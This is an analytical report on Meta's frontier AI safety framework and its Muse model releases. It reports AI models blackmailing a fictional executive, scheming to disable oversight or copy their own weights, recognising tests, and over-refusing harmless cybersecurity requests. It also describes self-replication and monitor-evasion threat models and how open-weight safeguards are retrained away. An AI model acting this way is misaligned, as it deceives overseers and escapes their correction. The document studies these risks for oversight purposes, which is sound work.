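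Muse Spark did better on narrower tasks, each covering a single stage of an attack. It solved 19 of 27 at least once in 20 attempts. Meta acknowledges that reliable performance on single stages may give meaningful uplift to attackers who can handle the other stages themselves.

It is doubtful that the new wording lowered the high threshold for cyberattacks. Under the new wording, a model that gets a skilled gang past a network's defenses looks like a material factor in the attack, even if the gang does everything else. That model might also have met the 2025 test, which required only a significant improvement in performance on key tasks. But in Meta's 2026 example for network attacks, the model has to complete the attack itself. Meta does list automating a single bottleneck step among its harder tests, but it doesn't say what result would earn a model a high rating. It rated Muse Spark moderate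 because the model could not "meaningfully enable" the cyber scenarios, which sounds stricter than "substantially contribute".

Meta's rating is still defensible. One success in 20 attempts on an isolated task is weak evidence of real help, and skilled attackers already have tools for many of these steps. A model that performs most stages reliably but cannot yet link them would be harder to rate. Under the definition it should probably be rated high, but under Meta's example for network attacks it could be rated moderate.

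### After April 2026

Later in 2026, Meta renamed its framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and may have changed the thresholds again. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it did not list the new thresholds but referred readers to a post called "Developing Capable Models Responsibly" for details. The new framework's text was not available for comparison, so it is unknown whether "material factor" and the 75 percent cutoff still apply.

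## Has a framework visibly changed what Meta released?

Meta's framework may have changed one release in 2026. In April Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private, and Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, attributed this to risks that appeared during training. In October Meta published the weights of a later version and promised to publish the full evaluation report later. Meta's other releases are weaker evidence of the framework's influence, because a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same choices.

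Quartz (2026) described the closed launch of Muse Spark as a departure for Meta, which had built its identity in AI around its open Llama models. Some later Muse models have been open and others closed.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | Risk before safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Closed | High for chemical and biological weapons; moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control | Moderate or lower |
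| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 (date of report) | Closed | High not ruled out for chemical and biological weapons or for cyberattacks | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer | August | Open | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Muse Wonder | October 12 | Closed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Open | Not stated in the launch post | "Met the thresholds"; no level stated in the launch post |

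Meta may well have rated the models marked "unconfirmed". It also rated a closed variant of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* puts the risk of offering that variant in the Meta AI assistant at moderate or lower.

### Muse Spark

Meta's high rating for Muse Spark came from two groups of chemical and biological tests. One group covered skills useful for both medicine and weapons, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Meta found that the model substantially outperformed human experts on some of these. Muse Spark scored 96.8 and 92.3 on the two parts of ABC Bench included in Meta's summary. That benchmark includes designing DNA, evading DNA order screening and automating liquid handling in a laboratory. The other group tested the bottleneck steps of an actual attack.

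Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and built systems to deter people who keep trying and to monitor users' activity over time for suspicious patterns. The deployed assistant refused 98.0 percent of the requests in one set of biological tests and 99.4 percent in a set about chemical agents. The model was easier to manipulate in longer conversations. When another AI system adapted its attack over several turns, Muse Spark broke Meta's general content rules in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 37.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta says that describing all its safeguards would weaken them, so outsiders have to trust the company for part of the final rating.

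For loss of control, Meta tested whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to evaluate it, hide its abilities during tests, or evade automated monitors. It found the model too limited to do these things. But Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any model the group had examined before. This complicates Meta's finding, because a model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual. Meta looked for this effect and found it in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision.

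According to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, Wang said in an interview with Bloomberg that Meta's earlier approach to openness no longer fitted its most advanced models. He also said Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary after early training flagged elevated risks, including biological ones.

Meta's test results support the part of this account about risk. They also show that the evidence Meta had in April was not enough to justify publishing the weights. Meta assumed that users would have no access to the weights, so it did not test what attackers could do by retraining the model. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons, because the planned launch did not include an API, the interface through which outside software can use a model. Under the April framework, an open release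 would have needed a new assessment.

But the framework constrained Meta only if Meta would otherwise have published the weights. Wang's account suggests that it might have, and Meta told reporters at the launch that it hoped to open future versions. However, Quartz reported that Meta was considering selling access to selected partners, which is easier when nobody can download the model for free. An executive asked why a model is closed also has an obvious reason to mention safety before revenue.

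If a framework did affect the release, it is also unclear which one. Meta spent nine months developing Muse Spark and dated the new framework one day before the launch, so the 2025 version was in force when the risks emerged in early training. That version forbade the release of high-risk models, but it also let Meta compare a model with existing ones, which could have justified a moderate rating. In the summary of the interview, Wang refers to the risks but not to a rule. Meta's staff may have acted out of concern about the model, whatever the framework required.

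A smaller effect is easier to see in the trials Meta ran before launching Muse Spark. Meta switched on the chemical and biological safeguards before giving early versions of the model to a small percentage of its users. It connects these trials with the framework's rules for limited deployments. A framework can produce routine precautions like this without blocking anything.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter model to imitate the larger Muse Spark, a process called distillation, according to a copy of Meta's model card that the Hugging Face user arpecious posted in *Optime 30B*. Meta does not appear to have published a risk rating for Glimmer.

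The framework may not have required one. The April version covers any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model processes. For Glimmer to reach the limit, Meta would have had to train it on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 560 trillion tokens.

Developers have typically reported using tens of trillions, so Glimmer was almost certainly below the limit, unless Meta also counts the computation used for Muse Spark.

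The framework could still have applied to Glimmer for another reason. It also covers models that probably match one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, as it had judged Muse Spark. Glimmer probably lost much of its specialist knowledge in becoming so small, and if so Meta had good reason not to apply the framework to it. But a distilled model can keep some of the larger model's skills, and a short published test of Glimmer's knowledge of biology would have settled the question. Without one, the release is poor evidence about the framework, because the framework may never have applied to it.

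### Muse Spark Open and its evaluation report

Muse Spark Open is much harder for Meta to explain. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, so it comes from the family that Wang said was too risky to open. It has 816 billion parameters, 27 times as many as Glimmer.

Meta covered safety in three short paragraphs of the launch post. It acknowledged that open weights raise their own considerations and said it had given the model extra safety training for that reason. It wrote that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It also said it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks under its newly renamed framework, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta referred readers to a model card on Hugging Face for detailed results and said a full evaluation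 report would be "available soon".

If the new framework resembles the April one, a model could meet those thresholds in two ways. Meta might have found that the model's risk was moderate even without safeguards, or it might have rated the risk high and concluded that the safeguards brought it down. The launch post does not specify which.

The history of the Muse Spark family makes the second possibility more likely. Meta rated Muse Spark high before safeguards and could not rule out the same rating for Muse Spark 1.1. Version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable as 1.1. If so, Meta's decision depended on safeguards that still work once anyone can download the model, and Meta could no longer rely on monitoring users, which had helped lower Muse Spark's rating. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced tools for retraining the model. An adequate report would therefore have to cover the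 retraining attacks that Meta left out in April.

In the April framework, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report for each release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". It also promised to update a report "promptly" when circumstances materially changed its assessment of a model's risk, giving the move from closed deployment to open release as an example. In the Muse Spark report, Meta added that it would provide further reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts. Publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 falls under all three commitments.

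Whether Meta broke the promise is harder to establish. "Timely" sets no specific deadline, and a report can be connected with a deployment without appearing on the same day. The current copy of the Muse Spark report is dated April 28, twenty days after that model's launch, so Meta either published or revised it then. The renamed framework may also contain a different promise. It is unconfirmed whether the full report on Muse Spark Open has since appeared. If it had not appeared by December 5, Meta would already have taken 51 days, which would be difficult to call timely.

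Meta has a partial defense. It wrote that it had evaluated the model before the release, so the missing report does not mean that it skipped testing, and it published some results immediately in the model card. Outsiders could also download the model and test it themselves, which they could not do with Muse Spark. But they could not learn from the weights why Meta had approved the release. The April framework requires preparedness reports to explain that decision, give the ratings, describe how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and compare the model with similar ones.

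The order of publication also matters more for an open model, because Meta cannot withdraw the weights if outside experts find a serious mistake in the report. A report published after the weights is still useful, but it cannot serve as a check on the decision to release them.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 later than it had planned. On August 10, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to release them "in the next few weeks", but Meta took more than nine weeks. It might have spent the extra time on safety training after a poor test result, in which case the framework would have delayed the release. It might equally have been preparing the model to run on Apple computers or negotiating with hosting companies. The August promise was reasonable if Meta had already finished the open-weight evaluation, but otherwise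 Meta had announced the outcome before completing the tests.

### Why the record is hard to read

Meta is not known to have cancelled any Muse model because of its framework. Critics can take this as a sign that the framework doesn't constrain Meta, while Meta can reply that its models were safe enough to release with the safeguards it had. A simple calculation shows that the record is only weak evidence for either view.

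Suppose a toothless framework never blocks a release, while an effective one would block one in ten. The chance that an effective framework blocks none of four releases is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent, so the record is only about 1.5 times as likely if the framework is toothless, as critics claim. If the models were so dangerous that an effective framework would have blocked half of them, that chance falls to 0.5^4, or about 6 percent, and the ratio rises to 16. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how dangerous the models were, which is what outsiders know least about.

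Meta's decisions to keep models closed are no easier to interpret. The company's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as its most capable models. Meta offers both through its API and its coding product, but only subscribers can use the larger one. Wang's remarks about biological risks came before this launch and concerned Muse Spark. His general claim that openness no longer suits Meta's most advanced models would cover Muse Wonder too, but it is not a finding about what Muse Wonder can do.

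Meta has good commercial reasons to keep such a model closed. It trained the model in a data center that draws about a gigawatt, built it on larger base models than Muse Spark's, and plans to use it to develop specialized models for its own products. If Meta published the weights, competitors could sell access to the model without having paid to train it, and could use it to develop their own specialized models.

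Of Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder, Meta shares the more capable models less freely. Glimmer, the smallest, has an Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Muse Spark Open has Meta's own license, with limited commercial terms, and Muse Wonder has no public weights. Caution could explain this pattern, because more capable models are usually more dangerous, but so could commercial interest, because they are usually worth more.

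Muse Spark Open's license limits commercial use, which slightly supports the commercial explanation. Such limits protect Meta's revenue but would not stop a terrorist, who would ignore them. When Meta released the weights of version 1.2, it had also already developed Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, which surpassed it.

Competition can push a company towards openness as well. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) connects Glimmer's release with Mark Zuckerberg's aim of making American open models the best in the world, ahead of Chinese ones. A company with that aim would want to publish a model that can compete with the Chinese ones, while keeping its best model to sell. Meta did both in October, whatever part its framework played.

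Even safeguards that burden users do not prove that a framework required them. Muse Spark on its own refused 11.0 percent of harmless requests about cybersecurity, and the added defenses of the Meta AI assistant raised the figure to 30.3 percent in the assistant's faster mode. Meta had rated the model's cyber risk moderate or lower before safeguards, a level at which the framework requires no specific protection. Meta accepted these refusals for some other reason, so it might also have built the chemical and biological safeguards without being required to.

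### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Meta may already have some of the best evidence. Under the April framework, Meta outlines how it plans to deploy each covered model, including whether the release will be open or closed, and uses the plan to decide which tests to run. If Meta had planned to release Muse Spark openly and changed the plan after the biological tests, dated copies of both plans would come close to proving Wang's account. A plan for a closed release from the start would suggest that the tests did not affect the decision about the weights, although Meta's staff might have chosen a closed release because they expected the framework to rule out an open one.

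Meta could publish the risk rating Muse Wonder would receive if its weights were open. If that rating were moderate even after attempts to retrain the model for harm, the framework would not be the reason Meta keeps the model closed. A high rating would be less conclusive, because Meta might have kept it closed to make money anyway.

The report on Muse Spark Open could show whether an earlier version failed and whether Meta held back the release until it had fixed the problem, if it includes dated results from before and after the additional safety training. If the model passed the first time, the framework probably did not cause the delay between August and October. If retraining restored dangerous abilities that Meta had rated high, the company would have to explain how the model met the thresholds.

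The clearest test would be a model that Meta had a commercial reason to release and a safety reason to withhold. A small model with unusual skill in biology might be worth little as a paid product, while publishing it would win Meta goodwill among researchers. If Meta tested such a model, rated it high risk and kept the weights private, commercial motives would not easily explain the decision.

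## Which risks do the frameworks leave out?

Meta's 2025 framework covered people misusing AI but left out the dangers of an AI system acting on its own. In April 2026 Meta filled much of this gap by adding loss of control and requiring every leading model to be tested for it. But the example scores it set for a model's behavior are lenient, and it left self-replication, the danger most specific to open weights, on a list of subjects for further research.

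### What was missing in 2025

All the outcomes on Meta's 2025 list involved cyberattacks, large-scale scams, or chemical and biological weapons. The list had no entry for three related dangers:

- Misalignment: a model pursues goals that its developer and users did not intend, possibly while hiding this from them.
- Autonomy: a model can carry out long series of actions without human direction. Safety researchers worry most about a model that could copy itself to other computers and pay to keep the copies running.
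- AI self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check the results.

Meta did plan to take deception into account, because a deceptive model makes test results unreliable. It also planned to consider automated AI research, because this could improve a model's other abilities. But neither could raise a model's rating by itself.

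Meta's 2025 definitions would have made it hard to give a deceptive model a higher rating, even if Meta had wanted to. Meta defined threat scenarios as descriptions of how "different threat actors" might achieve a catastrophe, which excluded any catastrophe without a human attacker. In the April 2026 version, Meta defined them as real-world events and included threat actors only "as relevant".

Three other leading developers already had rules for some of these dangers. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. A higher threshold covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

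Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework on February 4, 2025, the day after Meta published its own. The update set thresholds for AI research and for what it called deceptive alignment. A model would reach the first deception threshold if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control.

OpenAI's framework at the time, from December 2023, included a category for model autonomy that covered self-replication and self-improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI kept self-improvement as a full category but moved self-replication and the undermining of safeguards to a research list.

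| Risk | Meta, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, March 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | Research only | Threshold | Threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | None | Threshold | Threshold | Research only | Research only |
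| AI self-improvement | None | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Deception and evading oversight | Considered in testing | Threshold | Safety argument required at the AI research threshold | Research only | Threshold |
| Self-replication | None | None | None | Research only | Research only |

Meta was therefore behind the other three companies on self-improvement but not on self-replication. None of the three had a self-replication threshold by April 2025, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included one in earlier versions of their frameworks before dropping it.

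Meta's list of outcomes was supposed to cover future models, since Meta wrote that the outcomes "do not reflect current capabilities of our models". So even if its models were nowhere near automating AI research in early 2025, that is a weak reason for leaving that risk off the list.

### How the criteria exclude slow and poorly understood harms

Two of Meta's four criteria for listing an outcome explain most of what is missing from its framework. To count as "plausible", an outcome needs at least one threat scenario that Meta can simulate. Meta wanted a framework it could put into practice, decisions based on evidence, and a focus on the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present.

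It is reasonable to limit a framework to risks that can be tested. If a company writes a rule against dangerous deception but has no way to test for it, executives will apply the rule by intuition, and outsiders will have nothing to check. But the criterion treats a risk nobody can test as if it did not exist. A developer can fail to simulate a danger because the danger is unrealistic or because the science is still immature.

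Deception is especially hard to test for in simulations, because a model that can distinguish a simulation from real use may behave well only in the simulation. Simulations are therefore least reliable for the models that most need testing.

Still, researchers had already built usable simulations when Meta published its framework. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave six models a goal and let them discover that their overseers stood in the way. Five of them, including Meta's Llama 3.1, schemed in at least one test. The tests included chances to switch off an oversight mechanism and to copy what looked like the model's own weights to another server. Meta could have written a scenario about evading oversight that met its own criterion.

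The other criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable", excludes harms that are both slow and at least partly repairable. If AI-written propaganda steadily reduced trust in elections over ten years, the total damage might exceed that of a major cyberattack, but it would not qualify because it would be gradual and partly reversible.

A slow harm can qualify if nobody could repair it afterwards. The gradual loss of human oversight might meet this condition, because an organization whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI may be unable to take back control. But it would be hard to show that this loss meets the plausibility criterion, since a laboratory test can't easily reproduce ten years of change in how people work.

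Meta kept both criteria word for word in April 2026, but changed what it counted as an outcome so that loss of control would meet them.

### The loss-of-control section

When Meta announced the April framework, it presented the new section on loss of control as part of a broader range of risks. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that power. The definition covers only systems that could have a significant effect on the world.

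Meta starts from a disaster and works backwards in its other two areas, but for loss of control it starts from the failure of a safeguard. It reasons that many of the possible disasters are unforeseeable, but that the paths to them involve the same few failures. Meta assumes that catastrophe would eventually follow, because it considers it unrealistic to expect a system outside human control to always perform as intended.

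Meta lists two such failures and tests for them in two stages.

| Outcome | Threat scenarios | First stage: can the model do any of these? | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment | New abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them; or behavior in tests fails to predict behavior in use | Consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more; change its test results selectively when testers try to elicit this | Do the research work of a senior Meta engineer, or substantially speed up AI progress; recognize tests and adapt to them without detection |
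| Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts its monitors; or it adapts its behavior to evade them | Carry out a side task that conflicts with its main task, while still doing the main task well | Identify the monitoring system and evade or disable it without detection |

In the side-task test, testers might tell a model to repair a program and also to plant a flaw in it. They compare how well the model makes repairs alone with how well it makes them while planting the flaw. If the quality of the repairs hardly drops, someone who looked only at the repairs would have no reason for suspicion. This first stage measures only whether the model can do both jobs, and the second stage tests whether it can get past a monitor.

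A model that meets any of the first-stage conditions goes to the second stage. Otherwise, it is rated moderate or lower.

Whether a model meets the two-hour condition depends on what Meta means by "consistently". METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, estimated in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about two and a quarter hours. It succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take people less than half an hour. Elsewhere in the section Meta writes "in most cases", which suggests it would accept a success rate not far above half.

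The ambiguity matters less for the leading models of 2026, which can do much longer tasks. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as a model that "excels at long-horizon tasks" and complex software engineering. The first stage now sends almost any leading model on to the harder tests, as a cautious first check should.

In the second stage, a model meets the conditions on evading tests and monitors if Meta "cannot rule out" that it can do so. This is a strong feature because uncertainty counts against the model, but Meta did not apply the same standard to the condition on AI research.

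Meta's measure of faster AI progress is weaker. The company would consider progress substantially accelerated if models saturated new benchmarks within six months of publication, scoring too high for the tests to distinguish between them. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, with at least two recent benchmarks in each field released within an 18-month period.

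If the two benchmarks in a field came out 18 months apart and models took six months to saturate the second, Meta would confirm the acceleration two years after the first appeared. That is a long delay in detecting a process that people fear because of its speed. Harder benchmarks that take longer to saturate could also hide an acceleration. However, Meta does not have to wait for this evidence, because a model that can do a senior engineer's research also meets the condition.

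If a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and further threat modeling to decide between the high and critical levels.

### Are the acceptance levels demanding?

The tests above mainly measure what a model can do. In the second stage, Meta also looks at what the model tends to do, since a model able to deceive its monitors may rarely try. Meta's examples of acceptable scores are at least 40 percent on the MASK benchmark and at most 50 percent on one it calls Agent Misalignment. These levels apply once a model can, for example, complete the two-hour software tasks or carry out a hidden malicious task without spoiling the one its user requested.

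MASK measures whether a model says what it believes. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company that Alexandr Wang ran before joining Meta, published it in March 2025. They first ask the model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to act as a company's press officer during a scandal. They count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so honest mistakes don't count.

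Meta's 40 percent honesty threshold can be read in two ways, because a model under pressure can also dodge the question. The usual score counts every response except a lie as honest, so a model could lie in 60 percent of cases and still pass. The leading models in the original study lied in roughly 20 to 60 percent of cases, so nearly all of them would have met the threshold a year before Meta set it. A stricter score counts only clearly honest answers, which no model in that study gave much more than half the time. On that score, 40 percent would have been fairly demanding by 2025 standards.

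Meta does not specify which score it uses. If it uses the usual one, its level is looser than the one adopted in August 2025 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's level allows a model to lie in fewer than half of cases.

Meta does not describe Agent Misalignment in the framework either. The name most likely refers to the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. In the best-known test, a model manages a fictional company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair, and the testers count how often the model blackmails the executive. Other tests cover offenses such as leaking confidential documents.

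Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rarely did so. By late 2025, Anthropic reported rates close to zero for its newest models. A limit of 50 percent would have ruled out some of the worst performers of mid-2025, but it is far above the rates developers have since shown they can achieve.

Both levels therefore look lenient beside scores from 2025, unless Meta uses the stricter version of MASK. A model could blackmail the fictional executive in half of its runs and still be acceptable. Meta could reply that the testers designed the scenario to corner the model, so a 50 percent rate there does not imply a similar rate in ordinary use. That is true, but a careful model has an easy alternative to blackmail even when cornered, so it is reasonable to ask for a much lower rate.

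Stricter numerical limits would only partly help, because these tests are public. A model may have been trained on them, or it may recognize them and behave well for that reason. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark was unusually aware of being tested.

The levels also bind Meta only loosely. Meta calls them illustrative and subject to revision, and it combines the results with other evidence in a "holistic assessment", so a model that missed one would not automatically be blocked.

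### What remains outside the binding rules

The April framework has a separate section for "emerging" outcomes, which Meta considers potentially catastrophic but too hard to test at present. Findings about them do not by themselves change a model's rating. Meta puts the following dangers there:

- Escape from containment, for example by a model that exploits a security flaw to copy its own weights out of the company.
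- Self-replication, in which a model acquires money and computing power and runs more copies of itself.
- The gradual loss of human oversight, as organizations come to depend on AI and their staff lose the skills to question it.
- Nuclear and radiological weapons.
- Attacks by AI systems that control physical machines, such as swarms of drones.

The claim that tests are too immature is least convincing for self-replication. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests parts of self-replication such as obtaining a model's weights, renting computers and passing identity checks. Success on these parts does not prove that a model could survive on its own. But Meta accepts similar evidence in its first-stage checks, which use a simple task as a proxy for a complicated danger. It could have added a replication check that led only to further testing.

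Gradual loss of oversight is harder to test for, and it may not result from any single model release. It also worries Wang, who has the final word on Meta's deployments. In November 2026, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The April framework has a threshold for self-improvement but none for such a handover.

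Meta says it leaves out nuclear weapons because attackers lack materials more than they lack expert knowledge. This is a good reason to rank nuclear weapons below biological ones. It applies less well to radiological weapons, since hospitals and industry use radioactive sources that are much easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium. Meta offers no separate argument for leaving out radiological weapons.

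The list of emerging outcomes omits manipulation. Meta covers it only where it serves a scam or another cyberattack. OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold that September for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

Meta left itself ways to respond to these dangers. It promises to list other risks if its threat modeling shows they meet the four criteria. It also says that new catastrophic risks it "cannot adequately characterize or bound" could justify a critical rating. But it attaches this to the rule on models that uniquely enable a threat scenario, and a truly new risk would not have a scenario yet.

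Meta also promises to publish a model spec describing how it intends its models to behave, including accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. It will test models against the spec and publish the results. Poor results could embarrass Meta into fixing a model, but the framework does not tie them to any rating.

### Copies that Meta cannot monitor

Meta's loss-of-control rules suit models it runs on its own computers better than models with open weights. Meta writes that loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including use inside the company. But its planned safeguards include systems that detect dangerous behavior during deployment, and Meta can run these only where it runs the model.

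Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that runs 10,000 tasks before release has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. If the developer then hosts the model and it performs a million tasks a day, the company's logs will contain about ten incidents a day. Staff can notice the pattern, retrain the model and replace it everywhere.

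Now suppose a thousand organizations each run their own copy on a thousand tasks a day. The same ten incidents happen, but about ten organizations see one each, and each may dismiss it as a fluke. Even if one of them reports the problem and Meta fixes it, the old copies keep running until their owners replace them.

The people running a copy of a model can normally shut it down, so publishing the weights does not in itself amount to loss of control as Meta defines it. They also have good reasons to watch an agent that handles their own files and money. The danger comes from careless operators, operators who want the model to run unsupervised, and any copy that can keep itself running against its operator's wishes.

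Self-replication is the more important of the two containment problems for open models, because a model whose weights are already public does not need to steal them. To spread, it would have to acquire computers and money and avoid being shut down, and Meta left those abilities in the research section. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, so it could not spread unnoticed across ordinary laptops. But Meta lists several cloud services that offer the weights, and a copy with enough money could rent the hardware.

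In 2025 Meta listed better methods for "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as a research priority. The April 2026 version of its framework changed this to "post-deployment monitoring of models". The new wording can still include open models, but it no longer singles them out, although they are the hardest to monitor.

Meta may have again changed which risks it covers in the renamed framework that it applied to Muse Spark Open. In the launch post, Meta said its evaluation covered "the most severe risks" but did not list them, so it is unconfirmed whether Meta now has a threshold for self-replication, or whether it tested the model for that ability before publishing the weights.

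## Can safeguards count towards a safe rating once the weights are public?

Under Meta's April 2026 framework, the company may release a high-risk model once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. Critics object that this makes sense only for a model on the developer's own servers. People who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests or run it without the developer's filters. The safeguards would then lower the model's risk rating without stopping the determined attackers the framework is meant to guard against.

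The objection is strong, and Meta's text addresses only part of it. The text requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain an openly released model. But its numerical example of an acceptable safeguard against biological weapons is a refusal rate, which may apply only to the unmodified model.

### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A company that hosts a model can protect it in several ways, but only some of these protections come with a download.

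| Safeguard | Where it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | In the weights | Every official copy has it, but users can train it away |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software that runs beside the model | Users can leave the software out |
| Usage logs, rate limits and identity checks | On the host's servers | Absent when people run the model themselves |
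| Repairs after someone finds a flaw | In the developer's current version | They reach only the users who choose to update |

Meta publishes one of its filters, LlamaFirewall, for anyone to use. This helps companies build safe products on open models, but an attacker will not install it.

OpenAI acknowledged the difference when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

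A moderate rating for a hosted model therefore does not carry over to its published weights.

### How durable are built-in refusals?

Outside researchers have found that refusals give little protection against people who modify a model. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models in 2026 and got past the safeguards of every one.

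The team's paper, *TamperBench* (2026), also covers defenses that researchers designed to survive retraining, and most of these failed too. Their inventors often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best withstand several hundred steps. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, gave a lower range, from a few dozen steps to perhaps two hundred, but estimated that removing dangerous material from the training data improves resistance about tenfold.

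People who design a defense tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, but attackers can try anything. A company's tests of its own safeguards are therefore stronger evidence if outsiders have also tried to break those safeguards.

More training by the developer does not reliably help either. *TamperBench* compared raw models with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. In one model family the raw versions seemed to resist tampering better, and in another the assistants did.

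People also use modified models outside the laboratory. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had explicitly trained them to lack safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Vicens's January 2026 Reuters article, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reports that researchers found hundreds of copies of open models running without their guardrails. An attacker who can download an altered copy does not need to know how to train models.

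CBS News brought the issue to a wider audience in October 2026 with *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That month it also published *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, which covered research by Tech Against Terrorism in which three in five AI models failed a safety test. That figure alone does not show whether open models did worse than closed ones, or how a model that passed would behave after someone retrained it.

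Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, partly defends developers in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*. He writes that attempts to remove refusals from the largest models may fail and often make the models perform worse. These difficulties could deter amateurs, and they may apply to a model as large as Muse Spark Open. But they protect the public only until one skilled person succeeds and shares the result.

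Developers can also point out that hosted models are far from secure. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that users can still talk popular chatbots into answering dangerous requests. But a host can respond by closing the user's account or improving the filter, whereas the developer of an open model can't restore safeguards that users have removed from their own copies.

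### Meta's reply in the April framework

In its April 2026 framework, Meta considers attackers who retrain an open model and also makes two commitments relevant to the criticism. Before publishing a model's weights, Meta will itself train the model in the dangerous fields to try to find the upper limit of what it could do. Meta also will not deploy a model rated high for chemical and biological weapons without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand attack well enough to bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

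If read strictly, these commitments would rule out most open releases of high-risk models. If attackers can retrain a model until it stops refusing, its refusals cannot reduce the risk from those attackers to moderate. On this reading, Meta has written the critics' point into its rules.

A looser reading is also possible, because Meta does not specify how much retraining a safeguard must survive. A defense that holds for 100 training steps but breaks after 1,000 could pass or fail, depending on when the testers stop. Meta considers only attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy and threat scenario", and it decides what is realistic. For an open model, a realistic attacker could be anyone with a modest budget for renting computers, and that attacker can keep trying for years.

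### Does a refusal rate mean anything for a modifiable model?

Meta's example of an acceptable safeguard uses BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta requires the model to refuse or otherwise respond safely to at least 80 percent of the requests, or at least 40 percent under a "typical" set of attacks.

These are low figures even for a hosted model. A model could meet the first while giving unsafe answers to one request in five from people who made no effort to trick it. Under attack it could give unsafe answers to 60 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made the same request three times would get at least one unsafe answer with a probability of

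1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94%.

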